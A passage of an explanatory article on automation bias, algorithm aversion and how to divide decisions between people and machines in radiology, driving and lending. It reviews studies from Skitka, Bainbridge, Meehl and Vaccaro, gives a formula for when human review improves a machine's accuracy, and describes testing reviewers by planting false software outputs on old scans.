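# Automation bias and the choice between human and automated decisions in medicine, driving and finance

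## The ways to share a decision between a person and a machine

Automated systems now take part in decisions that people once made by themselves, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, when a car should brake and who gets a loan. Someone has to decide how much of each decision to give the system. For example, a car buyer might be offered two self-driving cars. Both drive without supervision, have a better record than human drivers, reach their destinations sooner and suffer less wear, but one costs 10 per cent more and has a manual mode that lets the owner take over. In an experiment based on this offer, most people wanted the manual mode (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024, *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*; described in Dinerstein, 2024, *The Illusion of Control*).

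An owner may pay extra for a manual mode in a self-driving car. The car drives better than she does on average, so taking over at random moments would make her journeys more dangerous. The manual mode makes her safer only if she can tell when the car is about to go wrong and has the time and skill to do better. She may leave the car alone while it makes a mistake, or take over when it was driving correctly. A radiologist with diagnostic software and a loan officer with a credit score run the same two risks. The owner may also want control for its own sake, which may be a good reason, but somebody should work out how much accuracy is lost.

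### Five decision arrangements

A decision arrangement settles who decides and who may intervene. There are five.

| Arrangement | Example | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | A doctor reads a chest X-ray without software | Finds the evidence, weighs it and decides | Nobody decides |
| The person advised by a machine | Software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist | Judges each mark, searches the unmarked areas and decides | Nobody decides |
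| The machine with a person able to override it | A car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road | Watches, and takes over when the car errs | The machine's decision stands |
| The machine alone | A trading program places orders too quickly for anyone to review them | Sets limits beforehand and examines the results afterwards | The machine's decision stands |
| Cases split between them | A lender's software approves clear applications and passes doubtful ones to a loan officer | Decides the doubtful cases | The doubtful cases wait and the others go through |

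The last column matters because a person's fatigue has different effects under different arrangements. Under advice, a tired radiologist causes delay, whereas under override, a tired driver in effect agrees to whatever the car does next. The buyer's car belongs in the third row if it has a manual mode and in the fourth if it doesn't. The lender's applications are sorted by a deferral rule, and whoever writes that rule makes a decision about every later applicant.

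According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, full automation often works best when the task needs no flexibility and the system seldom fails. Few of the contested decisions in medicine or driving fit that description.

The way a person and a machine share a decision in practice can also differ from the official arrangement. If a loan officer approves every recommendation, the machine is in effect deciding alone. The same is largely true if a car's manual mode gives the driver only one second's notice to take over. Arnestad and colleagues point to self-driving crashes as cases where people may have the option to take control but not the time or ability to use it.

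### Automation bias

Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. The psychologist Linda Skitka, who studied it for NASA's Ames Research Center, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds in *Automation*. A commission error happens when someone follows a wrong instruction or warning without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it, as when a doctor treats a disease that the software wrongly diagnosed. An omission error happens when someone fails to notice a problem because the machine did not detect it, as when a doctor overlooks a fracture because the software did not mark it.

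Skitka measured both with a simplified flight simulator. Eighty undergraduates kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka warned this group that the aid could fail but said the other instruments were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong directive six times.

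The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. Only one of them followed none of the six.

Students with the aid still did better overall, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. If people behaved the same way at every level of reliability, which is doubtful, the aid would stop helping overall once it failed on roughly one event in five. This calculation also treats every event as equally important, so an aid that helped with a thousand trivial readings but led users to miss one engine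 fire would score well.

Automation bias can therefore occur even when a machine improves decisions overall, and finding it does not prove that the machine should be removed. It is also easy to confuse with three other things.

Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. It concerns attention, whereas automation bias concerns the weight a person gives to the system's output. The two overlap, since a driver who has stopped watching the road will miss whatever the car misses. But someone can look carefully and still accept the machine's output over other evidence. Skitka distinguished people who act before seeking other information from people who notice a contrary reading and discount it. To tell the two groups apart, Skitka ran further experiments with the automated output and the other information both in plain view. More time to check may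 help the first group but will probably do little for the second.

Justified trust in a machine can lead to the same mistake as automation bias. A family doctor who accepts a potassium value from a laboratory analyser usually has nothing better to go on. If the analyser is wrong, she makes an error but is not biased, because following it was the best rule available to her. The students in Skitka's experiment lacked that justification because they had a reliable gauge in front of them.

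Errors can also come from a lack of skill. A radiologist who misses a tumour with software might have missed it without. Only a comparison on the same cases, with and without the machine, can settle this. The figure of 0.18 in Skitka's unaided group shows that the events were easy to notice for people who had to look for them.

### Algorithm aversion, and how one reviewer commits both errors

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting or overruling an algorithm in favour of a human judgement that is no better or is worse. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term to describe how forecasters often choose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm, although such algorithms predict more accurately. Watching the algorithm at work made people more averse to it, even when they saw it beat the human. The paper's explanation is that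 people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can modify it slightly.

An override alone does not show aversion, because a doctor who overrules the software may well be right if she knows something about the patient that it does not take into account. Showing aversion, like showing automation bias, requires a comparison, in this case between the person's decisions and the automated ones they replaced.

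*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, sums up earlier research as showing that operators often under-use automated aids and also rely on them too much. Skitka's students came close to doing both at once. They thought the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, yet they followed its wrong directives about two times in three. Sorting people into the trusting and the sceptical, and giving each group opposite advice, therefore fits the evidence poorly.

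A radiologist might trust her software too little and too much on the same morning. She dismisses some of its correct marks because last week she saw it mark a harmless shadow, and she hurries past the unmarked parts of each image because it usually marks everything worth seeing. Telling her to trust it more or less in general would make one of these faults worse, so she needs to know in which cases it goes wrong.

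### Where these ideas come from

Engineers met the problem in factories and power plants decades ago. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial processes that a computer keeps steady while an operator stands by for abnormal conditions, but also used some examples from aircraft cockpits. She starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and tries to remove him. The designer automates whatever he can, which leaves the operator with the tasks that the designer could not think how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

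Automation also takes away the practice that such a rescue requires. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who spends years watching can end up performing like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often. An operator in continuous control also knows what the process is currently doing. This awareness takes time to build, so manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. An operator who takes over in an emergency has none of these advantages, even though something is probably wrong and he needs more skill than usual.

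An operator can be asked to watch the automated system and call for help when something goes wrong, but Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A worse difficulty is that the plant has a computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must confirm that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task", since an operator cannot check the steps of a computer that decides faster and takes more into account. The operator can only ask whether the result looks acceptable,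 using the judgement that the designers had already found inadequate.

Bainbridge's short paper relies more on argument than experiment, and it applies most strongly where failures are rare and fast. She allows that a process that costs little to stop can stop automatically, and that operators who deal with frequent alarms keep their experience. A loan application can wait a day for a second look. A radiologist who still reads every scan stays in practice, but if software takes the easy scans, she may find the rest harder, because Bainbridge argues that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. She also observed that the supervisors of her day were former manual operators, relying on skills that their successors could not be expected to have. Operators intervene least in the most successful systems, so those systems may need the most spending on training.

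The FAA's *Automation*, later design guidance from the US aviation regulator, likewise warns that less active involvement may slow a user's response in an emergency and, over time, erode knowledge and skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument beyond automation, arguing that engineers tend to treat variability in human performance as a liability, although their own solutions would seldom work without it.

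In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined terms that researchers still use. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions, so it includes both automation bias and complacency. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and it includes algorithm aversion.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and designers often produce them by ignoring how rare the danger is. Suppose a monitor catches 99 of every 100 faults and raises a false alarm on one normal reading in 100. If one reading in 1,000 is a fault, then 100,000 readings contain 100 faults. The monitor catches 99 of them but also raises 999 false alarms, so about ten alarms in eleven are false. An operator who learns to ignore the monitor is responding reasonably to experience, but will one day ignore a real fault.

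Their fourth term, abuse, applies to designers and managers. It means automating a function without properly considering the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Abuse encourages both misuse and disuse. The term is useful because "bias" suggests a defect in the reviewer, when the cause may be a designer or manager who gave her 400 alerts a day and an hour to read them.

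### What "efficiency" covers

People defend automation as more efficient, which can mean at least four things: more accurate, faster, less laborious or cheaper. The buyer's self-driving car is better in several of these ways at once, which makes it an unusually clear example. Skitka's aid improved accuracy without reducing effort. Students who used it gave more correct responses, but they found the work just as difficult as the unaided group did and were no better at keeping the symbol on its target.

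Checking a computer's decisions can make performance worse than working without the computer. Bainbridge reports a study by Ephrath in which this happened because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. Oversight can also slow the computer. If a person must follow the details of its decisions, it has to use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even where a quicker method exists. A hospital that buys software to save its radiologists' time and then requires them to verify every output may improve accuracy but adds to their work. The hospital should state in advance whether it wants to save time or improve accuracy.

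Some reasons for keeping a person involved are unrelated to efficiency. Bainbridge expected substantial human involvement to last, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without a human component. Public acceptance may be reason enough to keep a person involved, but it does not make that person better at the task.

### The questions to answer, in order

Anyone choosing an arrangement or evaluating an existing one has six questions to work through. The order matters because there is little point in designing an elaborate override before finding out whether its users improve the decisions.

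1. Who decides better on the cases in question: the person, the machine, or the two together? The comparison has to name its measure, since the most accurate arrangement may be the slowest.
2. What do the actual reviewers do when the machine is wrong, and what do they do when it is right? Both halves need testing, or a cure for one error will pass unnoticed into the other.
3. Why do the people affected want a human in control, and how much accuracy or money would they give up for it?
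4. Which cases can go to the machine, and which should go to a person?
5. What time, information and practice does a reviewer need in order to override well?
6. Who answers for a mistake, and did that person have a real chance to prevent it?

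## Comparing the person, the machine and the two together

A hospital deciding how much authority to give its diagnostic software usually starts with evidence that the software reads scans more accurately than radiologists do, or that radiologists read them more accurately with the software than without it. Neither comparison is enough to decide whether the radiologist should make the final decision. For that, the hospital needs results for the person alone, the machine alone, and the person with the machine, which researchers call arms.

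Suppose, using invented figures, that radiologists alone read 80 per cent of scans correctly, the software alone 90 per cent, and radiologists with the software 86 per cent. Augmentation is the combined score minus the person's score alone, here a gain of six percentage points. Synergy is the combined score minus the better of the two individual scores, here a loss of four points. The seller can truthfully advertise the gain, although patients would get more correct readings from the software alone.

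Some researchers think a machine-alone arm is unnecessary. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that clinical practice needs to know whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, partly because regulators require human oversight. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, agree that this comparison, which measures augmentation, is useful where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. A hospital in that position can use it alone to decide whether to buy the software. But the hospital also decides how closely its doctors review each output, and regulators decide whether to require that review. Both need the machine-alone arm to know how much the review reduces accuracy.

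The person, the machine and the two together must also be tested on the same cases. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published predictions of how 3,000 Illinois prisoners would behave on parole, made by counting how many of 21 factors were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, but they made no prediction for a sizeable fraction of the men, while the count covered everyone. Grove and Meehl describe this comparison in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). They excluded similar comparisons from their own review because people who are allowed to skip cases tend to skip the hard ones. For the same reason, we can learn little about safety by comparing a robotaxi's crash rate on city streets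 in mild weather with that of people who drive everywhere in all weathers.

The correct answers should come from a source independent of the people being tested. Grove and Meehl suspect that a 1941 American study overstated its psychiatrists' accuracy in predicting how patients would respond to electroshock treatment, because a staff meeting at the same institution later judged the patients' outcomes. Sometimes nobody learns the correct answer, as when a lender refuses an applicant who might have repaid.

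### How a reviewer raises or lowers the machine's accuracy

Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *k* the retention rate (the share of its right answers that the reviewer leaves standing) and *r* the correction rate (the share of its wrong answers that she puts right). The final answer can be right in two ways. Either the machine was right and the reviewer left it alone, which happens in *a·k* of all cases, or the machine was wrong and she corrected it, which happens in (1 − *a*)·*r*. The accuracy of the team is therefore

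**T = a·k + (1 − a)·r**

Without the reviewer it would be *a*. Subtracting *a* from both sides shows that review helps only if

**r(1 − a) > a(1 − k)**

The left side is the share of cases in which she corrects an error and the right side is the share in which she spoils a correct answer. With invented figures for 1,000 cases and a reviewer who keeps 95 per cent of the machine's right answers, the break-even looks like this:

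| Machine's accuracy (*a*) | Right answers she spoils | Machine's errors | Correction rate (*r*) she must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 of 900 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.98 | 49 of 980 | 20 | 245%, which is impossible |

With the better machine, a reviewer who caught all 20 errors would still leave the team at 95.1 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for the machine alone. She is no more careless than before, but she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. To improve on the machine's result, she would have to spoil fewer than 20 of the machine's 980 right answers.

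Rearranging the condition gives *r*/(1 − *k*) > *a*/(1 − *a*). If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. At 98 per cent, she must be more than 49 times as likely. Meeting this demanding condition depends on how well she can tell the machine's right answers from its wrong ones, and her own accuracy as a diagnostician matters only as far as it helps her do that.

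Automation bias lowers *r*, and algorithm aversion lowers *k*. Suppose again that *a* is 0.90, and that a good reviewer has a *k* of 0.95 and an *r* of 0.60. The team scores 91.5 per cent. If automation bias halves her *r* to 0.30, the team scores 88.5 per cent, which is worse than the machine's 90 per cent alone. If her *r* stays at 0.60 but aversion lowers her *k* to 0.90, the team scores 87 per cent. The five-point drop in *k* lowers the score more than the thirty-point drop in *r* because the machine gives nine right answers for every wrong one.

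If the hospital warned its biased radiologists to be more sceptical, and this moved them from the 88.5 per cent case to the 87 per cent case, they would catch twice as many of the machine's errors but make more mistakes overall. An audit of missed errors would still show an improvement.

The formula is true by definition, but a reviewer's *k* and *r* can change. People may become less careful as a machine improves, and its remaining errors may be harder to spot, so rates measured on last year's software are a poor guide to this year's. The condition also compares the team only with the machine. If the person alone does better than the machine, the team has to beat the person too.

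When a question has only two possible answers, human review helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. A hospital or lender could check this in its own records. When there are more than two possible answers, some overrides replace one wrong answer with another, and these are left out of the count.

### People against formulas

In psychologists' early comparisons of people with machines, the machine was usually a formula that a clerk could apply. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of turning the facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over and perhaps discusses them with colleagues. In the statistical (or mechanical) method, an equation or table combines them. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. According to a later summary by Grove and Meehl, the statistical method did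 at least as well as the clinical method in every one.

In one early study, counsellors and an equation each predicted the grades of college freshmen. The equation used only an aptitude test score and a high-school record. The counsellors had both of these plus further test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted about as well as the equation for women and worse for men.

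*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed the later studies of health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10 per cent more accurate on average. In an early account of the same project, Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies. They treated results as roughly tied unless the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in eight, and the remaining 64 were roughly ties. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. The eight studies in which they did better had no subject, profession or other obvious feature in common, and clinicians' experience made little or no difference to their accuracy.

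When the two methods are equally accurate, cost is still a reason to prefer one. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But the results concern how to combine facts, and somebody has to collect them first. Grove and Meehl accepted that a formula could include a clinician's rating or a nurse's note that a patient seemed withdrawn. People can then supply observations that no instrument records, which the formula weights.

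These comparisons lack a third arm, in which a clinician reads the formula's prediction before deciding. She might do better than either the formula or a clinician working alone. Many clinicians told Grove and Meehl that the dispute was needless because they used both methods. Grove and Meehl replied that the methods often disagree. If an equation predicts that Jones will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, the school cannot both admit and reject him, so it needs to know which method is right more often.

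That reply is sound if the school must favour the same side in every disagreement. But a committee that could tell when its own judgment should prevail would do better than either method alone. Only an experiment that tests the person, the machine and the two together can show whether people can tell.

### What the three-arm experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They began with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported how well the person, the AI and the two together performed, in enough detail to compare them. These papers described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, because many experiments tested several conditions or used several measures.

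Vaccaro and colleagues put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large augmentation gain. Average synergy was negative, as people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The baseline for synergy is a little harsh, because the better of two measured averages tends to be the one that chance has favoured. There were also signs that journals preferred studies showing augmentation, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no such signs for synergy.

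The loss came from the experiments in which the AI alone beat the person alone, where the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. When the person alone was better, the combination beat both by 0.46. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

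They illustrate this with a pair of tasks from a single set of experiments, in which the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy all stayed the same:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People judging hotel reviews scored 14 points higher with the AI than on their own, but four points lower than the AI alone. In the bird task, people were better than the AI, and the two together scored higher than either did alone.

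Different mistakes by the reviewers could produce these totals. By the team-accuracy formula, 69 per cent could come from people who kept about 94.5 per cent of the AI's right answers and corrected none of its errors. It could also come from people who kept 85 per cent of its right answers and corrected about 26 per cent of its errors. The first group needs help finding mistakes, and the second mostly needs to override the AI less often. A designer cannot tell which change is needed from an experiment that reports only the final accuracy.

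Combinations also lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, but gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or image. That gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average loss does not reliably predict the result at any given hospital or bank.

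Since the search ended in June 2023, it covers few of the generative systems people now use. The loss might also have been fading by then. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall loss or gain.

In a later analysis, the same researchers still found that people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only experiments with generative AI and drew on an almost entirely different set of papers. Their October 2026 release includes 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes. People with AI did better than people alone by an effect size of 0.53. They did worse than the better party by 0.35, or by 0.20 when outlying experiments were removed.

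Only 171 of those 1,955 effect sizes came with an AI-alone arm. Most researchers in this field still run a comparison that cannot detect a loss of synergy, and those who include an AI-alone arm may study unusual tasks. The method also calls for some caution, because AI agents searched for the papers, judged which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. Still, two sets of experiments with different kinds of AI showed a similar pattern, so the earlier result is unlikely to have been a quirk of the systems available in 2020.

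Results in medicine are similar. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 studies in clinical settings and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician and AI together rarely do better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgement first. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, which fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that AI improved people's performance more where the machine was stronger than the person. A junior doctor may improve a great deal with AI and still perform worse than the AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, consider the evidence on clinicians working with language models preliminary and highly uncertain.

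### Why combinations fall short

A person and a machine can make different mistakes and still fail to help each other. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of written case descriptions in which groups of several people and several AI systems gave the most reliable diagnoses, because the people and the AI systems could make up for each other's errors. A lone reviewer will also often be right where the machine is wrong, but she must work out which cases those are. Someone who guesses at random will also be right on many of the machine's errors, without knowing which they are.

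Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, note that synergy is well documented where a statistical rule combines independent judgements by people and AI. Such a rule does not depend on anyone's feeling about who is right in a given case. However, every case needs a full human judgement, and perhaps several.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article by psychologists, lists baggage screening and face matching among the tasks where people reduce the accuracy of a system that is better than they are. It suggests that reviewers want to contribute, especially when they are responsible for the result, and that they underestimate the system even after seeing its record. Both tendencies would lower *k*. A radiologist who has agreed with the software 40 times in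 a row may feel that she is not doing her job, and so disagree the next time for a weak reason.

### Whether to remove the person

The researchers who measured the loss from combining people with machines do not draw the obvious conclusion that a machine should decide alone when it outperforms both the person and the two together. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone calls giving up on collaboration the wrong lesson and wants organisations to learn which forms of it work. The In-Mind article rejects removing the person because that would fix performance at the AI's level and give up any chance of synergy. This is a weak argument for keeping the person involved today, since the AI by assumption already outperforms the team, and synergy that may be achieved later cannot help a hospital's current patients. The better reasons for hesitating are the differences between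 the experiments and the decisions people want to base on them.

The experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers and found that participants typically did a single session with a median of 30 trials, without practice or feedback on whether their answers were right. Ten studies did give feedback in some conditions. Synergy was slightly positive in those conditions, at 0.12, compared with −0.17 elsewhere, though neither figure clearly differs from zero. When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, synergy was −0.31. When they received both, it was 0.30, but that estimate is based on only 24 effect sizes. No study varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so the difference may be due to the tasks.

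Even professionals with years of practice may have this problem. A loan officer may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and a radiologist may never hear what became of a patient. Vaccaro and colleagues did not find in 2024 that the type of participant made a significant difference to synergy. In *AutoAnalysis*, workers recruited from online platforms gained less from AI than other people did, which suggests that experiments relying on them understate augmentation, but not that experts would beat the machine.

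Accuracy also counts every error equally. Where five women in 1,000 have cancer, a program that never reports cancer is 99.5 per cent accurate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that software reads mammograms with 98 per cent accuracy, and that the reviewer keeps 95 per cent of its right answers and corrects half of its errors. In 1,000 scans she corrects ten errors and introduces 49, so accuracy falls from 98 to 94.1 per cent. But if the ten are missed cancers and the 49 are healthy women called back for another scan, many people would accept the exchange. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, review is worth having if an error she corrects would have done more than 4.9 times as much harm as an error she introduces. If she is dismissing cancers that the software had found, review is worse than the fall in accuracy suggests. The comparison therefore needs *k* and *r* for each kind of error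 separately.

Vaccaro and colleagues also allow that a person may be worth keeping in radiology and bail decisions if she prevents rare but very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate and cheaper on average. Her presence alone does not ensure that she will. There is little evidence on whether people prevent such errors, because experiments seldom include enough cases for rare errors to appear. Some experiments in the 2024 review used as few as 15 images. Even a program that makes no disastrous error in 300 test cases could, by the usual statistical bound, make one in every hundred cases.

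A machine's accuracy may drop after the test if conditions change, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a recession alters who applies for loans. Grove and Meehl responded to a similar objection from clinicians, who said that published formulas might not fit their own patients. They answered that a formula with a large lead over clinicians elsewhere would be unlikely to lose all of it, and that the clinicians' own rules of thumb had also come from other patients. This answer is convincing for a simple formula used in a slightly different clinic, but less convincing for an image classifier, which may depend on features of the old scanner that nobody knew about.

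Adding a person does not necessarily help with unfamiliar cases, either. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 experiment by a different Liu and colleagues, who tested human-AI teams on three difficult tasks using cases unlike those the AI had learned from. The teams did no better than the AI alone. A person could still be useful for noticing that conditions have changed and switching the machine off, but could do this by auditing a sample of answers every week instead of reviewing each one.

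A correct label in an experiment does not by itself benefit anyone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most researchers measured short-term task performance and seldom measured effects on patients or the health system. Trials with practising physicians can follow patients further, but an earlier diagnosis helps only if somebody acts on it. AI may also help without improving accuracy. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised study in which people working with AI screened cancer patients for trials as accurately as people reading the charts by hand, and took much less time. A comparison of accuracy alone would show no gain from adding AI.

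Each of these objections is a reason why a published average may be wrong, in either direction, for a particular hospital or bank, so none of them justifies putting the person back in charge by default. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have, and she recommends randomised experiments that compare the person, the machine and the two together. Grove and Meehl thought a clinic could check a formula cheaply by having someone tally hits and misses over a few hundred cases. That would show roughly how often a good machine is right and how often its reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one. But a machine that is right 98 per cent of the time makes only about six mistakes in 300 cases, which is too few to show whether reviewers catch them.

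## Testing for automation bias

Good software makes so few mistakes that a hospital could wait months before it saw enough of them to judge how its radiologists respond. It can find out sooner by taking old scans whose correct diagnosis it knows from later tests, falsifying the software's output on a few of them, and recording what the radiologists do.

### How to run the test

The falsified outputs should cover both of the errors that Skitka distinguished. On some scans the software marks a harmless shadow as a tumour, and on others it leaves a real tumour unmarked. A control group reads the same scans without the software. The hospital assigns radiologists to the two groups at random, since those who volunteered for the software might be better or worse readers than their colleagues. It then scores the scans with planted errors separately from the others, and measures automation bias on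 those scans as

**accuracy without the machine − accuracy with the machine's wrong advice**

Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 radiologists read the same 50 scans, and that half of them have software that gives wrong advice on ten:

| | Ten scans with planted errors | Other 40 scans | All 50 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| With the software | 50% | 92% | 83.6% |

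The effect is 80 − 50, or 30 percentage points, because radiologists with the software got half of the ten scans wrong but would probably have got a fifth wrong without it. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the software had helped and miss that it had also misled radiologists. The second row also gives the correction rate (50 per cent) and the retention rate (92 per cent) for the team-accuracy formula.

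Some researchers give the control group error-free output instead of no output. In this example, such a group would score about 92 per cent on the ten scans, and the gap would grow to 42 points. Only 30 of those points would be harm from bad advice, because the other 12 would come from good advice that only the control group received.

Radiologists can also make mistakes unrelated to any error by the software. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, therefore counts an answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This rule excludes wrong answers that differ from the AI's, but a trainee might have given the same wrong answer unaided, so the rule does not replace a control group.

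Like Skitka's aid, diagnostic software can cause automation bias and still improve accuracy overall. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Per 1,000 readings, errors fell from 128 to 36, and the AI caused up to 18 of those 36.

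### Why a high agreement rate proves nothing by itself

A hospital's records already show how often its radiologists agree with the software, but that figure can't replace a test for automation bias because it doesn't show whether the software was right when they agreed. Suppose the software is right on 950 of 1,000 scans, and two radiologists each agree with it on 950. The first overrules only the software's 50 errors, so she is right on all 1,000 scans. The second accepts all 50 errors and overrules 50 correct answers, so she is right on only 900.

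A radiologist who never disagrees with imperfect software has let some errors through, but she might have made the same errors without it. A low agreement rate doesn't rule out automation bias, because someone can overrule the software often and still accept most of its mistakes.

### Flight simulators and scans

The flight-simulator experiment that Skitka published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999 had a control group without the aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students missed 41 per cent of unannounced events with the aid and 3 per cent without it, so the effect by the formula above is 38 percentage points. The scoring was lenient, since Skitka counted students as having noticed an event if they responded at all, even by pressing the wrong button.

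The experiment had no such comparison for wrong directives, because the unaided group received no directives. The true baseline was probably close to zero, because students who could see accurate gauges had little reason to respond to a problem the gauges did not show.

Pilots make these errors too. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, almost all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. The pilots later said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Aviation Today also mentions a study by other researchers that did have a comparison group. In that study, 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with paper checklists.

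The choice of baseline matters more for mammograms, where the right answer is less obvious than on a gauge. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy at every level of experience.

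The comparison, however, is between mammograms with right suggestions and those with wrong ones. Nobody read them without suggestions, so the fall in accuracy includes the loss of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test with that baseline, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On ten of the scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there.

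| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly: suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable: without AI | With the AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

False alarms on the brain scans had a large effect on inexperienced readers and none on very experienced ones. But each level had only three readers, so one unusually stubborn expert could account for much of the difference. The mammography study had more readers, and even its most experienced group got over half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

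### Whether expertise protects people

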